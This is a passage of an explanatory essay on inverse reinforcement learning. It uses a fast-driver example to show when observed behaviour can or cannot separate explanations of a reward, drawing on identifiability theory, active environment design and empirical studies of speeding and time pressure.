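Two situations are enough to apply this to driving, because the formula allows a reward to depend on the action. The driver is either on the road or has arrived. As before, the chance of arriving in each step is 0.8 when driving fast and 0.4 when driving slowly, and the discount factor is 0.9. The noise parameter is 1, and the observer sees the driver go fast 90 percent of the time. Subtracting the formula for slow driving from the formula for fast driving gives

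liking for speed = log(0.9/0.1) − 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.4) × G = 2.20 − 0.36G,

where G is the value of having arrived minus the value of being on the road. Going fast raises the chance of arriving by 0.4, which is worth 0.36G after discounting. Whatever this doesn't explain of the driver's preference for going fast has to come from speed itself. The liking here is what remains after fuel and risk, so a liking of zero means that any enjoyment of speed just makes up for them.

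If G is 0, the driver likes speed by 2.20 units per step. If G is 6.1, the driver is indifferent to speed and hurries only to arrive. If G is 10, the driver dislikes speed by 1.40 units per step but drives fast anyway to arrive. All three cases reproduce the 90 percent exactly. The model doesn't keep track of time, so it can't distinguish between possible reasons for wanting to arrive. A large G could come from a deadline, a high value placed on time, or a meal waiting at the destination.

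More recordings would make the 90 percent more precise, but they couldn't improve the estimate of G, because raising G by one unit and lowering the liking by 0.36 leaves the behaviour unchanged. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this situation for rewards built from known features. Changing the reward along some directions doesn't affect the agent's policy, so no number of demonstrations in that environment can show where along those directions the true reward lies.

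Some methods choose between the two explanations by assumption. Cao and colleagues argue that maximum entropy IRL, a widely used family of methods, often in effect treats the agent as short-sighted, as if every situation had the same value. That sets G to 0 and attributes the whole preference to a liking for speed. Other methods assume that the reward doesn't depend on the action. In the two-situation example, this makes the liking for speed zero and G equal to 6.1. An observer could therefore reach either conclusion about the driver, depending on which standard method they chose.

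Cao and colleagues prove that observations from a single environment can identify the reward, up to a constant, when the process ends at a fixed time. Their theorem requires that the reward for each action stay the same from step to step, that the agent's actions lead to sufficiently varied situations, and that the observer already know the reward for ending in each situation. In the driving example, if nothing depended on where the driver ended up, the last step would show directly whether the driver likes speed, since there would be no other reason to hurry.

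With a deadline, however, the final reward is the loss from not having arrived, which the observer is trying to find out. If that loss is unknown, the observer can still exchange 0.36 units of liking for one unit of G at every step, so a minute-by-minute record of the approach to nine o'clock doesn't remove the ambiguity.

### Adding another road

Suppose the observer also watches the driver on a road that ends at a ferry. The ferry leaves on its own schedule, so the chance of arriving in each step is 0.4 at either speed. Driving fast no longer gets the driver there sooner, so only how much the driver likes speed affects the choice. The three reward functions now predict fast driving 90, 50 and about 20 percent of the time.

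Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the same reward function governs an agent's behaviour in two environments that differ enough, in their transition probabilities or in the discount factor, then the observer can recover it up to a constant. "Enough" has an exact meaning. Write w and w̃ for two functions that assign a number to each situation, and mark the second environment's discount factor and probabilities with a tilde as well. The environments differ enough if

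w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′)

can hold for every situation and action only when w or w̃ is constant.

The left side is a change to the reward function that wouldn't affect the agent's behaviour in the first environment, and the right side is one that wouldn't affect it in the second. The condition therefore rules out any change, other than adding a constant, that would leave behaviour the same in both environments.

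The motorway and the ferry road pass this test. On the ferry road, speed has no effect on what happens next, so the right side of the equation is the same for fast and slow driving. The left side differs between fast and slow driving by −0.36 × (w(arrived) − w(road)). This difference must be zero, so w has the same value in both situations and is constant. An observer who sees the driver go fast half the time on the ferry road can conclude that the liking is zero and that G on the motorway is 6.1.

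Observations from a road that looks quite different can still fail to distinguish between the reward functions. Suppose that on a slower country road, the chance of arriving in each step is 0.443 when driving fast and 0.20 when driving slowly. The table shows how often each reward function predicts fast driving.

| G on the motorway | Liking for speed | Motorway | Ferry road | Country road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
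| 0 | 2.20 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 6.1 | 0 | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | −1.40 | 90% | 20% | 90% |

On the country road, a driver with no liking for speed has as much reason to hurry as before. The longer trip makes being on the road worse, so G rises from 6.1 to about 10. But going fast now raises the chance of arriving by only 0.24 instead of 0.40, so the product of G and this increase stays the same.

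Passing the test by a small margin doesn't help much either. If the chance of arriving at high speed were 0.46 instead of 0.443, the condition would hold, but the predictions would be 90.0, 90.7 and 91.2 percent. An observer would need thousands of recorded choices to tell the first two apart. Cao and colleagues note more generally that the equations need to be well conditioned, so that small errors in the observed frequencies don't cause large errors in the inferred reward. Choosing roads where the explanations predict clearly different choices is a separate problem.

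A change in the discount factor would also work in this example. A driver with a discount factor of 0, for instance, would care only about the present step and would choose as if on the ferry road. But changing the road is easier, because to use the discount factor the observer would have to find the same person in a more and a less patient state, or two people with identical tastes, and know how patient each was.

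The theorem also allows for cases where no reward function fits both sets of observations, which would indicate that something in the model was wrong. In the two-situation example, however, any pair of frequencies for fast driving fits some reward function. If the driver had a meeting on the motorway day but not on the ferry day, and the observer assumed that arriving had the same reward on both days, the calculation would still give an answer, and nothing in it would reveal the mistake. Observations on a third road could reveal the inconsistency.

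### When the remaining ambiguity matters

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise test for when the leftover ambiguity is harmless. The ambiguity doesn't matter for an intended use if all the reward functions that would have produced the same data give the same result for that use. If any two of them give different results, the data may not be sufficient.

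By this test, the data are sufficient for copying the driver on the motorway, because all three reward functions in the table give the same result there. They are insufficient for predicting the driver's speed on the ferry road, where each function gives a different result.

Skalse and colleagues also work out which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of data unchanged. For a noisily rational agent whose reward can depend on the situation, the action and the next situation, they find two kinds of change that do not affect its policy.

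One is potential shaping, which gives every situation a credit. The agent loses the credit of the situation it leaves and gains the discounted credit of the next one. For example, a driver might gain a bonus for passing the halfway point and lose it on arrival, adjusted for discounting. Over the whole trip, these gains and losses cancel out except for a fixed amount at the start, so they don't affect any choice. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this holds in every environment. An observer who gets the credits wrong can therefore still predict the driver correctly on a new road.

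The other is a redistribution of reward between an action's possible outcomes that keeps the action's average reward the same. It can make the fast driver's two motives hard to separate. Suppose one driver only wants to arrive and gains 5 units on doing so. On the motorway, a fast step then earns 0.8 × 5 = 4 units on average and a slow step 0.4 × 5 = 2. Another driver enjoys speed for its own sake, gaining nothing from arriving but receiving 4 units for every fast step and 2 for every slow one. Their average rewards on the motorway are identical, so they behave the same way there. On the ferry road, the driver who wants to arrive earns 2 units on average at either speed and has no reason to hurry, while the driver who enjoys speed still earns 2 units more by going fast.

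Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution can make predictions for a new environment almost arbitrary. If an action has different consequences in the new environment, then for any average reward we choose, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that average in the new environment. Suppose a fast step on the motorway has a reward of 11 if the driver arrives and −24 if not. The average is still 4, but on the ferry road it is −10. If the rewards are instead 1 for arriving and 16 for not arriving, the motorway average is again 4, but the ferry road average is 10. Slow driving has the same chance of arriving on both roads, so its average stays at 2. The first reward function therefore predicts slow driving on the ferry road and the second predicts fast driving, and we couldn't tell from any motorway recording which is right.

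The theorem depends on allowing rewards that few people would find plausible, such as a driver losing 24 units in every minute that they fail to arrive. Skalse and colleagues point out that if the reward can depend only on the situation and the action, redistribution disappears and less ambiguity remains. The two-situation example has this restriction, but its three reward functions still disagree about the ferry road. They differ by potential shaping that the formula has averaged over the motorway's chances of arriving. Those averages are wrong for the ferry road, so the differences don't cancel out there.

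Surprisingly, a noisy driver's policy reveals more about the reward than a perfect driver's, because the frequency of mistakes depends on how much reward they lose. An optimal policy stays the same under any change to the reward function that keeps the best actions best, so it is compatible with many more reward functions. Learning more from a noisy driver depends on modeling the noise correctly. A driver who slows down at random one time in ten, whatever is at stake, would also go fast 90 percent of the time, but the 2.20 inferred from this would not reflect the driver's reward.

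Asking the driver to compare completed trips on the same motorway could reveal something that their choice of speed doesn't. A driver chooses a speed before knowing how the traffic will turn out, so the choice reflects only average outcomes. The observer can describe two trips that took equally long, one driven fast but delayed by traffic and the other driven slowly on a clear road, and ask which was better. A driver who liked speed would have a reason to favour the fast trip, while one who only wanted to arrive would not. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons between whole trips determine the reward except for potential shaping that gives the same credit at every starting point, and the rewards for events that cannot occur in that environment.

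Those last rewards matter once the driver gets a new option. If there was no train on the day of the recording, neither the driver's speed nor any comparison of motorway trips shows whether the driver minds taking the train. The earlier predictions about the train assumed that none of the three drivers minded.

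## Finding circumstances that separate the explanations

When several explanations fit the recording, the observer can look for a circumstance in which they predict different choices and see what the driver does. For the three drivers in the worked example, the observer can start with a trip that has no deadline. Driver B slows to the pace of the traffic, while A and C still go fast, so a slow trip leaves only B. After a fast trip, the observer still has to distinguish A, who likes speed, from C, who values time. The free 25-minute train would do this, because C takes it and A drives. The 90 km open route would also work, because A takes it and C refuses.

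One well-chosen day can replace two tests. Suppose the driver has no deadline and can use either the long open route or the usual motorway. Then A takes the long route, B drives slowly, and C drives fast on the motorway.

The train is a better test than the long route, provided C doesn't mind trains. If the drivers choose noisily, with the same odds as before, A would take the long route only about 82 percent of the time, because A values it just 1.5 units more than the usual drive. A single refusal therefore doesn't rule A out. When the train is available, A drives about 95 percent of the time and C takes the train more than 99 percent of the time. But someone who values time and would give up 6 units to avoid a train carriage would drive, and the observer would mistake them for A.

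The rule also works only for explanations the observer has thought of. For instance, the observer would mistake the driver with a weak liking for speed and a weak deadline for B in all these tests unless fuel became cheaper.

### Why more of the same trips don't help

Each new recording multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of its probabilities under each. Suppose explanation A is that the driver likes speed, and B is that the driver has a time constraint. If fast driving to a meeting is certain under both, the ratio is 1, and even a thousand recordings of such trips don't change the odds. If we allow for some randomness in the driver's behaviour, the probability of a slow trip on a free day is about 5 percent under A and 95 percent under B, so one slow trip multiplies the odds in favour of B by about 19.

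When drivers' choices are partly random, observing more trips makes the estimates within each explanation more precise, but the frequency of fast driving still doesn't show whether a driver likes speed or has a time constraint. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this limit on what can be inferred from one environment to 2002 work by Magnac and Thesmar.

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) illustrates the problem with a person in a maze who walks to the nearest of three goals. The other two goals never appear in the data, however many trips the observer watches. Moving the walls so that another goal is nearest reveals it in one trip.

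### If the observer could build any environment

Amin and Singh show how fast an observer could learn the reward function if the observer had complete control over what each action leads to. Their procedure has two stages, both based on repeated halving.

The first stage finds the situations with the highest and lowest rewards. The observer pairs up the situations and builds an environment in which the agent can stay or move to the other situation in the pair. If it stays, the observer learns that its current situation is at least as good as the other. One environment can hold all the pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best situation. The observer finds the worst in the same way.

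The second stage places every other situation on a scale between the worst and the best. In each one, the agent can stay for good or accept a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst situation with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If it accepts, its present situation is worth no more than the gamble. The observer then repeats the test with a less attractive gamble if the agent accepted, or a more attractive one if it refused. Each choice halves the range of possible rewards for that situation, and again one experiment covers all the situations.

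With eight situations, the observer needs three experiments to find the best, three to find the worst, and seven more to place the rest to within a hundredth of the scale. In general, the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of situations and ε is the allowed error.

Nobody could use this procedure on a driver, who would have to accept a gamble between being home forever and being stuck in a jam forever. Amin and Singh themselves call such control unrealistic. The procedure does show that the ambiguity comes from observing behaviour in too few environments, and that behaviour alone would be enough to remove it.

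### Choosing among the circumstances available

Amin and Singh's other procedure is for an observer who can choose only from a fixed set of environments. It starts with the region of all reward functions that fit the behaviour so far. For each available environment, the observer works out what the agent might do there and how much of the region each possible result would eliminate. The environment's score is its worst case, the amount eliminated by the least informative result. The observer runs the environment with the highest score, removes the reward functions that the result contradicts, and repeats.

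We can apply this procedure to the three drivers by counting the explanations eliminated instead of measuring a region. Another trip to the meeting would eliminate none. A free day would eliminate at least one. A free day with the long route open would eliminate two whatever the driver did, so we would choose that one.

Amin and Singh prove that a greedy procedure, which chooses the best next experiment each time, comes close to the best overall plan, though it isn't always optimal. If the best possible strategy is guaranteed to eliminate a certain volume of reward functions in n experiments, the greedy procedure gets within ε of that volume in n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is an upper bound on the initial volume. For V = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 4.6n experiments. The proof relies on the fact that an experiment never eliminates more reward functions later in the sequence than it would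 have earlier.

They tested the procedure in the simulated mazes described earlier, where watching the agent in a single maze left an error of more than 5 on the worst-estimated square. Over 20 simulations, 25 mazes chosen by the greedy procedure reduced the average error to 0.27. The better of two methods that drew mazes at random reduced it to 0.97, which the greedy procedure matched with only 16 mazes.

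An error of 0.97 is almost as large as the reward on each of the five squares worth 1, so an observer could miss one of them entirely. With an error of 0.27, the observer can tell a square worth 1 from a square worth nothing. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, perhaps because the observer had no more to learn from typical random mazes. However, the agents were simulated and perfectly rational, and no driver shows an observer a complete policy.

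### Newer ways to choose

For each environment, Kleine Buening and colleagues find the plan that loses least on average across the reward functions that are still plausible. They then choose to observe the environment where that loss is largest. Suppose an assistant thinks a driver is equally likely to be A, who likes speed, or B, who drives fast only when short of time. On the way to a meeting, driving fast is best for both, so the assistant loses nothing by its uncertainty. On a free day, driving fast loses 3 units if the driver is B, and driving slowly loses 3 if the driver is A. Either plan loses 1.5 on average, so the assistant should observe the free day. An advantage of this criterion is that it ignores uncertainty that wouldn't affect the plan in any available environment.

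Villin and colleagues instead measure how much an environment would add to what the observer already knows. They calculate how strongly the agent's behaviour there would respond to small changes in each part of the reward function, and favour environments where it would respond strongly to changes in the parts the observer knows least about. Because an early estimate may be too poor to guide this choice, they first try the available environments in turn.

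That cautious start was unnecessary in their experiments. In sets of 100 random mazes, the version that chose mazes actively from the beginning needed about 20 demonstrations to do as well as 100 demonstrations taken from the mazes in rotation, while the version with a cautious start needed about 60. Choosing among the available environments did not help when they were all equivalent.

Surprisingly, the method often picked mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. A noisily rational agent wanders evenly through an open maze when every goal is blocked, which shows that it doesn't prefer any square it can reach over the others. The ferry road is a similar test for the fast driver, because driving fast there doesn't get the driver to the destination any sooner.

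These results come from simulated agents in small environments, and the method was given the correct noise level. Villin and colleagues also prove that some error remains in new environments that depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. If every drive available for observation is a commute to the same office, even the best choice among them may not show how the person drives on holiday.

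### When the task part of the reward is known

A driver's circumstances usually change without the observer causing it. Amin and colleagues study both this case and the case where the observer changes the circumstances. They divide the reward into a lasting part that belongs to the person and a part that belongs to the task.

If the observer can choose the tasks, about log(1/ε) demonstrations are enough to find the lasting part to within ε. The observer again halves the range of possible values with each demonstration, but does so by changing a known payment instead of the odds of a gamble. Suppose the observer offers Driver A money to drive slowly on a free day. A accepts 5 units, refuses 2.5, and then accepts 3.75 and 3.125. After these four offers, the observer knows that driving fast is worth between 2.5 and 3.125 units to A. The true value is 3.

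The offers show how much A gains from driving fast, but not why. On this road, a liking of 0.1 units per fast kilometre over 60 kilometres and a penalty of 0.6 units per minute over ten minutes both come to 6 units. They affect the choice equally, so no series of payments can separate them. Amin and colleagues prove that payments in a fixed environment are enough only if the available options differ in every relevant direction. Adding the 90 km route would meet this condition, because it offers more fast driving but takes more time.

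When the observer can't choose the tasks, an assistant proposes a plan for each task as it comes, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the plan falls short by more than ε. The assistant keeps a region of possible reward functions, in the shape of an ellipsoid, and plans with the one at its centre. Each correction rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the assistant draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the other half. With d unknown weights, each between −1 and 1, this happens at most

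2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

times, which grows like d² log(d/ε). For three weights, say on speed, lateness and travel time, and an ε of 0.1, the limit is about 100 corrections. Amin and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid a number of mistakes that grows at least like d log(1/ε) in the worst case.

The bound limits the assistant's mistakes but doesn't guarantee that it learns the reward. If the driver makes the same trip to the same meeting every day, the assistant can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, without learning anything more about the driver's motive. It will learn more only when it guesses wrong on an unfamiliar trip.

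Both results assume the task part of the reward is known, but for the fast driver that part is the deadline, which the observer can't see. If B has a meeting the observer doesn't know about, the series of offers will converge on 7 units, the value to B of going fast on a meeting day. More offers would make that figure more precise but wouldn't show that it comes from the meeting.

### Data from several drivers

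An observer could also compare drivers who already use different roads, instead of following one driver to different roads. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for when this is enough. The test assumes that the agents share a reward function and choose noisily, as in the work of Cao and colleagues. Its condition is equivalent to the one Cao and colleagues proved, but a computer can check it directly.

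For each action a, the observer writes the tables I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ contain the probabilities of moving between situations in the two environments. Stacking these rows for all the actions gives one large matrix, whose rank is the number of independent equations it contains. With n situations there are 2n unknown values, n for each environment, and the data determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1.

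In the two-situation driving example, the rank has to be 3. The motorway and the ferry road meet this condition. The explanations made the same predictions on the motorway and the country road, yet this pair also seems to meet the condition because the chance of arriving on the country road at high speed was rounded to 0.443. With the exact value, 51/115, the rank is only 2.

Rolland and colleagues therefore offer a safer version for estimated probabilities, which measures how far the matrix is from losing a rank. That distance is about 0.16 for the ferry road and about 0.0002 for the country road. An observer who knows the probabilities to only three decimal places can't distinguish the second distance from zero.

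They also prove that if the description of the situation includes something that changes independently of what the agent does, then observing any number of agents isn't enough to identify the whole reward function. For example, a driver may be happier on sunny days, but the driver's choice of speed can't show this because it doesn't affect the weather.

Failing to recover the true reward function often does no harm. In a simulated grid with changing wind, Rolland and colleagues found that data from four agents who had faced different winds was enough to predict good behaviour under any wind, even though the recovered reward function was not the true one.

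The assumption of a shared reward function is harder to accept for real drivers. Suppose the motorway recordings come from someone who is indifferent to speed but in a hurry, and the ferry-road recordings come from someone who loves speed. Both might drive fast 90 percent of the time, and an observer who combined their records would conclude that both love speed. Rolland and colleagues point out that one agent in an environment that changes over time would also supply the necessary data. It is more reasonable to assume that one person's tastes stay the same, though the observer may have to wait for the environment to change.

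### Waiting, intervening, checking a calendar, asking

An observer who keeps recording will eventually see a free day, a closed road or a cancelled meeting. Waiting for these takes little effort and doesn't disturb the driver, but several things tend to change at once. Free days often fall on weekends, when the roads are emptier and there may be children in the car. If the driver slows down on Saturdays, the lack of a deadline is only one possible reason.

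Changing the circumstances on purpose avoids this problem. A travel assistant could suggest leaving ten minutes earlier on some randomly chosen mornings, with the same meeting and the same road. With 45 minutes available instead of 35, B would slow down, but A and C would not. On other mornings, the assistant could offer a train ticket. Villin and colleagues designed their method for settings such as driving simulators, where it is easy to change the environment but hard to collect demonstrations. A real driver's car records every trip anyway, but each intervention needs the driver's cooperation, so the observer should choose the changes that best separate the explanations.

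An observer with the driver's calendar can test the explanations on existing recordings by comparing speeds on days with trips to meetings against speeds on free days. The calendar provides some of the task information that Amin and colleagues assume the observer has, but it doesn't show how much the driver minds being late. It may also leave out commitments such as the school run. An entry at nine o'clock doesn't prove that the meeting caused the fast driving, because A, the driver who likes speed, has meetings too.

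Asking the driver is the quickest option, but a vague question gets an answer like "I was in a hurry," which fits both B and C. *Masked IRL* (2025), which combines demonstrations with descriptions in words, warns that language is too ambiguous to be a reliable guide on its own to what someone wants. A better question describes a circumstance that separates the explanations, such as "Would you have taken a train that got you there five minutes sooner?"

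*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates questions of this kind for robots. The method samples several reward functions that still seem plausible and computes the best route under each. It then searches for the pair of routes whose comparison should provide the most information. It also varies the imagined surroundings, for example by turning grass into gravel, because two reward functions with the same best route in one place may have different best routes in another.

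Tung and colleagues tested this with 25 people, who answered six questions per task for each method. For a delivery robot navigating streets, the median correlation between the inferred and intended rewards was 0.78, compared with 0.57 and 0.38 for two other methods. But the researchers had told participants which preference to express, which for this task was avoiding asphalt. The study therefore shows that well-chosen comparisons can convey a preference efficiently, but not how accurately people report their own motives.

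A fast driver may lie about the reason, since speeding is illegal and a meeting sounds like a better excuse than enjoyment. Suppose 60 percent of drivers like A and 95 percent of drivers like B would blame a meeting when asked. Hearing about a meeting multiplies the odds in favour of B by only about 1.6, compared with 20 for one slow trip on a free day. The answer is still useful if it gives the observer something to check, such as the name of the meeting.

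### When the test changes the driver

All these comparisons assume that the driver's tastes stay the same while the circumstances change. But someone may enjoy speed on an empty road in summer and dislike it in the rain, or become more cautious after a near miss. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies rewards that vary over time, which it says may happen because preferences, conditions or tasks change. A driver may also still be learning the road. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that several earlier models of people's imperfect choices assume a fixed policy.

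Observing the driver on a free day helps separate the explanations only if there is some limit on how tastes can change. Otherwise, the observer could always say that the driver liked speed on Tuesday and not on Wednesday. The reward function can include some of this variation, such as a liking for speed only on dry roads. The observer then has to compare free days and meeting days in the same weather.

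Being watched can also affect how people drive. Suppose a driver has both A's liking for speed and B's deadline, and driving fast is worth 13 units to them on a meeting day and 3 on a free day. If knowing about the recording makes them uneasy about speeding, and this lowers the value of each fast trip by 5 units, they will still speed to the meeting but drive slowly on the free day. This is exactly what B would do, so the observer will miss the driver's liking for speed. Recordings from before the driver knew about the study would avoid this problem, if the driver agrees to their use.

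## Weighing the explanations with evidence about real drivers

An observer can use Bayes' rule to combine recordings from different days. The rule updates each explanation's probability according to how likely that explanation made the driver's choices. The probability before the recordings is called the prior, and the probability afterwards is called the posterior.

Suppose the three drivers have equal prior probability and choose noisily. As before, the odds of a fast trip equal e raised to the driver's margin. The table shows each driver's posterior probability after different recordings.

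| What the observer has seen | A (likes speed) | B (deadline) | C (price of time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fast trip to a meeting | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Ten fast trips to meetings | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| One fast trip to a meeting, then a slow trip on a free day | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| One fast trip to a meeting, then a fast trip on a free day | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.45 |

In the second row, ten trips to meetings shift the probability towards B, the driver with a deadline, only because of the strength we gave each motive. We assumed that B loses 10 units by being late. If B lost only 5, B's margin would be 2 units, and the same ten trips would give A a probability of 0.52 and B and C 0.24 each. An observer who doesn't know how strong the motives are should average over the possible strengths. If the same range of margins is equally plausible for all three drivers, each driver's probability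 stays at one third after ten fast trips.

The free day is better evidence because B slows down that day no matter how much B hates being late. But A's small lead over C in the last row again reflects only the assumed margins of 3 and 2 units. If the driver then turned down the free 25-minute train and drove, A's probability would rise to 0.99.

### What the priors should be

Equal priors are convenient but ignore survey evidence about why people speed. *The effects of time pressure on driver performance and physiological activity* (Rendon-Velez, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2016) cites two surveys of people caught speeding. In one, 33 percent of 9,470 offenders said they had been in a hurry, and in the other, 77 percent of 150 people said they had sped because they lacked time for the journey. Both answers fit C as well as B.

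*Effect of speed on flow and enjoyment for driving and rollercoasters* (Stephens and Smith, 2022) cites a British survey in which 23 percent of car drivers and 60 percent of motorcyclists agreed that they would really enjoy going fast. In the same survey, 24 percent of car drivers said they found it difficult to keep down to the speed limit, and 26 percent said they might break a limit they thought was too low. None of our three drivers speeds for either of these last two reasons, so a careful observer would reserve some probability for those reasons.

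These percentages cannot be used as priors yet, because people can both enjoy speed and be in a hurry, and because the 23 percent refers to all car drivers, not just those who drive fast. The observer needs the shares among people driving fast on this kind of road at this time of day. The time matters because drivers probably have more deadlines on a weekday morning than on a Sunday.

Suppose the observer instead starts with prior probabilities of 0.2 for A and 0.4 each for B and C. After a fast trip to a meeting and a fast free day, C replaces A as the most probable explanation, at 0.61 to 0.36. If the free day is slow, B reaches 0.88, compared with 0.86 under the earlier priors. Turning down the train still raises A to 0.99, provided the driver has nothing against trains. The priors therefore matter most when the observer has seen only car trips and has to decide whether the driver likes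 speed or puts a high value on time.

### Do people like speed for its own sake?

Personality partly explains why some people drive faster than others in the same circumstances. In *Predicting driving speed from psychological metrics*, Ju, Williamson and Wallraven (2022) had 124 students in Korea drive a difficult virtual reality course with no other traffic. A few days earlier, the students had filled in questionnaires, including one on sensation seeking, the tendency to look for intense new experiences and accept risks to get them.

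Students who scored one standard deviation higher on sensation seeking had an average speed about 2.4 km/h higher and a top speed about 6.4 km/h higher. The whole group averaged 65 km/h. Together, the eleven factors in the analysis, including gender, age and driving experience, accounted for 29 percent of the variation in average speed.

The result suggests that some drivers resemble A, but it doesn't separate a liking for speed from other motives. The students knew the researchers would record their lap times, which gave everyone a reason to hurry. A competitive student who was indifferent to speed would have driven fast too. The link with personality may also depend on the vehicle and the rider. *Sensation Seeking, Non-contextual Decision Making, and Driving Abilities* (Gianfranchi, Tagliabue and colleagues, 2017) sorted riders in a moped simulator into prudent, imprudent and insecure groups.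 Among the men, the prudent riders sought thrills and adventure more than the insecure ones did.

Stephens and Smith tried to measure enjoyment directly. They showed 204 people, mostly psychology students, videos filmed from the driver's seat on an ordinary road and asked them to rate their enjoyment of each one from 0 to 100. The average rating rose from 19.2 at 20 mph to 24.0 at 35 mph, and was 17.4 in congested traffic. The difference was statistically reliable but small. By comparison, the slowest rollercoaster video scored 46.

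The viewers weren't going anywhere, so a meeting can't explain their higher ratings for the faster videos, but valuing their time can. The researchers made the faster videos by speeding up the same footage, so a clip that lasted 35 seconds at 20 mph took 20 seconds at 35 mph. Someone who found the clips dull would have preferred the fast version because it ended sooner. Adding footage to make all the clips equally long would remove this explanation.

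Stephens and Smith attribute the enjoyment to flow, the absorbed state people are in when a task is about as hard as they can manage. On this theory, a bored driver speeds up to make driving more demanding. They cite a simulator experiment in which flow was highest in a moderately difficult race against the driver's own lap times, and lower on an easy country road and in a very hard race against expert opponents.

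If the driver enjoys flow, the reward function we wrote for A is wrong, because it gives A 0.1 units for every fast kilometre on any road. A driver who wants a challenge might enjoy a winding road at 80 km/h more than an empty motorway at 120, and might refuse the long open route because it is boring. An observer who used that route as a test would wrongly conclude that the driver got no pleasure from driving fast.

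### What time pressure does to a driver

To see how a deadline affects driving, Rendon-Velez and colleagues had 54 people drive the same simulated 7 km urban road without time pressure and then with it. For the first drive, the researchers told them to take a friend to the airport in a relaxed way. For the second, each driver had to finish in 80 percent of their earlier time, or in 7 minutes 20 seconds if that was longer. A recorded passenger chatted during the first drive and complained about being late during the second.

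Under time pressure, the drivers' average speed rose from 12.3 to 14.7 metres per second (44 to 53 km/h), and the average of their shortest gaps to the car ahead fell from 4.1 seconds to 1.0. This is the free-day comparison with real people, and it shows that time pressure alone can produce the behaviour in the recording.

The experiment doesn't show that the drivers had B's reward function. The time limit and the nagging passenger came together, so some drivers may have hurried to please the passenger or the experimenters. The relaxed drive also always came first, so practice could have contributed. Practice is probably not the main cause, because the average speed in an earlier training session was also 12.3 metres per second.

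Even under pressure, the drivers took 84 percent of their earlier time on average, so many of them probably missed the time limit. They could see the elapsed time on the dashboard, so a driver with B's fixed penalty would have stopped hurrying once the limit was out of reach, while a driver who minded every extra minute would have kept hurrying. Comparing speeds before and after the limit became unreachable could show which kind of deadline people respond to.

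Drivers who were fast without time pressure tended to be fast with it too, with a correlation of 0.67 between their speeds in the two drives. A lasting liking for speed could explain this, but so could lasting differences in how much drivers value their time or in how confident they were in the simulator.

How often the drivers looked at the clock was a better sign of a hurry than their heart rate or pupil size. They spent 2.3 percent of the time looking at it under time pressure, compared with 1.3 percent on the relaxed drive and 1.5 percent in the training session, when nobody was in a hurry. Average heart rate also rose, from 79 beats per minute on the relaxed drive to 82 under time pressure, and pupils widened, but both measures had been just as high in training. We could check whether our fast driver glances at the clock without waiting for a free day. Such glances would be evidence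 for B, since A gives the driver no reason to check the time.

Hurry in a laboratory may differ from hurry on a real road. *Motivating subjects to drive in haste using time pressure* (2016) describes experiments that combined time pressure with competition, rewards and other incentives. The choice of incentive made no significant difference, and the researchers concluded that time pressure and the novelty of the simulator together created the haste. On a real road, haste should depend heavily on how much the driver loses by being late.

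### A price of time from fuel prices

Economists have tried to measure the price of time from the speeds people choose. Wolff (2014), in *Value of time*, assumes that drivers choose the speed S that minimises

P × g(S) + VOT × t(S) + d(S),

where P is the price of petrol, g(S) the amount used, t(S) the travel time and VOT the value of an hour. The last term, d(S), covers everything else that changes with speed, such as the risk of an accident. At the best speed, the time saved by going slightly faster is worth exactly what the extra fuel and other drawbacks cost.

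Wolff used hourly speeds from eight sites on straight, flat, uncongested highways in Washington State between 2005 and 2008. When petrol rose by a dollar a gallon, drivers slowed by about 0.27 mph, from 70.82 to 70.55. This added 14 seconds to an hour-long trip and saved 4.6 cents of fuel at 4 dollars a gallon. With an average of 1.2 people per car, that implies each person's time is worth about 10 dollars an hour. Allowing for accidents and speeding tickets raises the figure to 12.70 dollars. The full range of estimates is 45 to 63 percent of the average wage.

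Wolff mentions the joy of speeding in a footnote and assumes that it has no effect, and the result depends on this assumption. If a driver enjoyed the extra 0.27 mph, that enjoyment would offset some of the fuel cost, leaving less for the time saved to offset. Enjoyment worth just under 6 cents over the hour would reduce the estimated value of time to zero, and the same speeds would then fit a road full of drivers like A.

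The response to fuel prices, which the study is built around, doesn't solve this problem. If drivers had slowed by 0.54 mph instead of 0.27, they would have saved twice as much fuel and lost twice as much time, and the estimate would still be about $10 an hour. The estimate depends mainly on how fast people already drive, which either motive can explain. Both A and C would slow down if fuel became expensive enough.

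Other patterns in the data are more helpful. Late-afternoon speeds were higher when local incomes were higher, and they fell by 0.15 mph for each additional percentage point of unemployment. Both effects would follow if the value of drivers' time rises with wages, and it is harder to see why unemployment would make drivers enjoy speed less. However, people with more money may also drive faster because they have better cars and mind fines less.

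Drivers also responded least to fuel prices in the morning and at night, and most on weekday afternoons. Wolff points out that trucks and commercial vehicles, whose drivers may be reimbursed for fuel, make up a larger share of traffic outside the late afternoon, which explains the weak response at both times. Deadlines could also explain the weak response in the morning, because many people have to be at work by a certain time and a driver with a strict deadline keeps the same speed when speed becomes more expensive. They are a less likely explanation at night, when few people have meetings.

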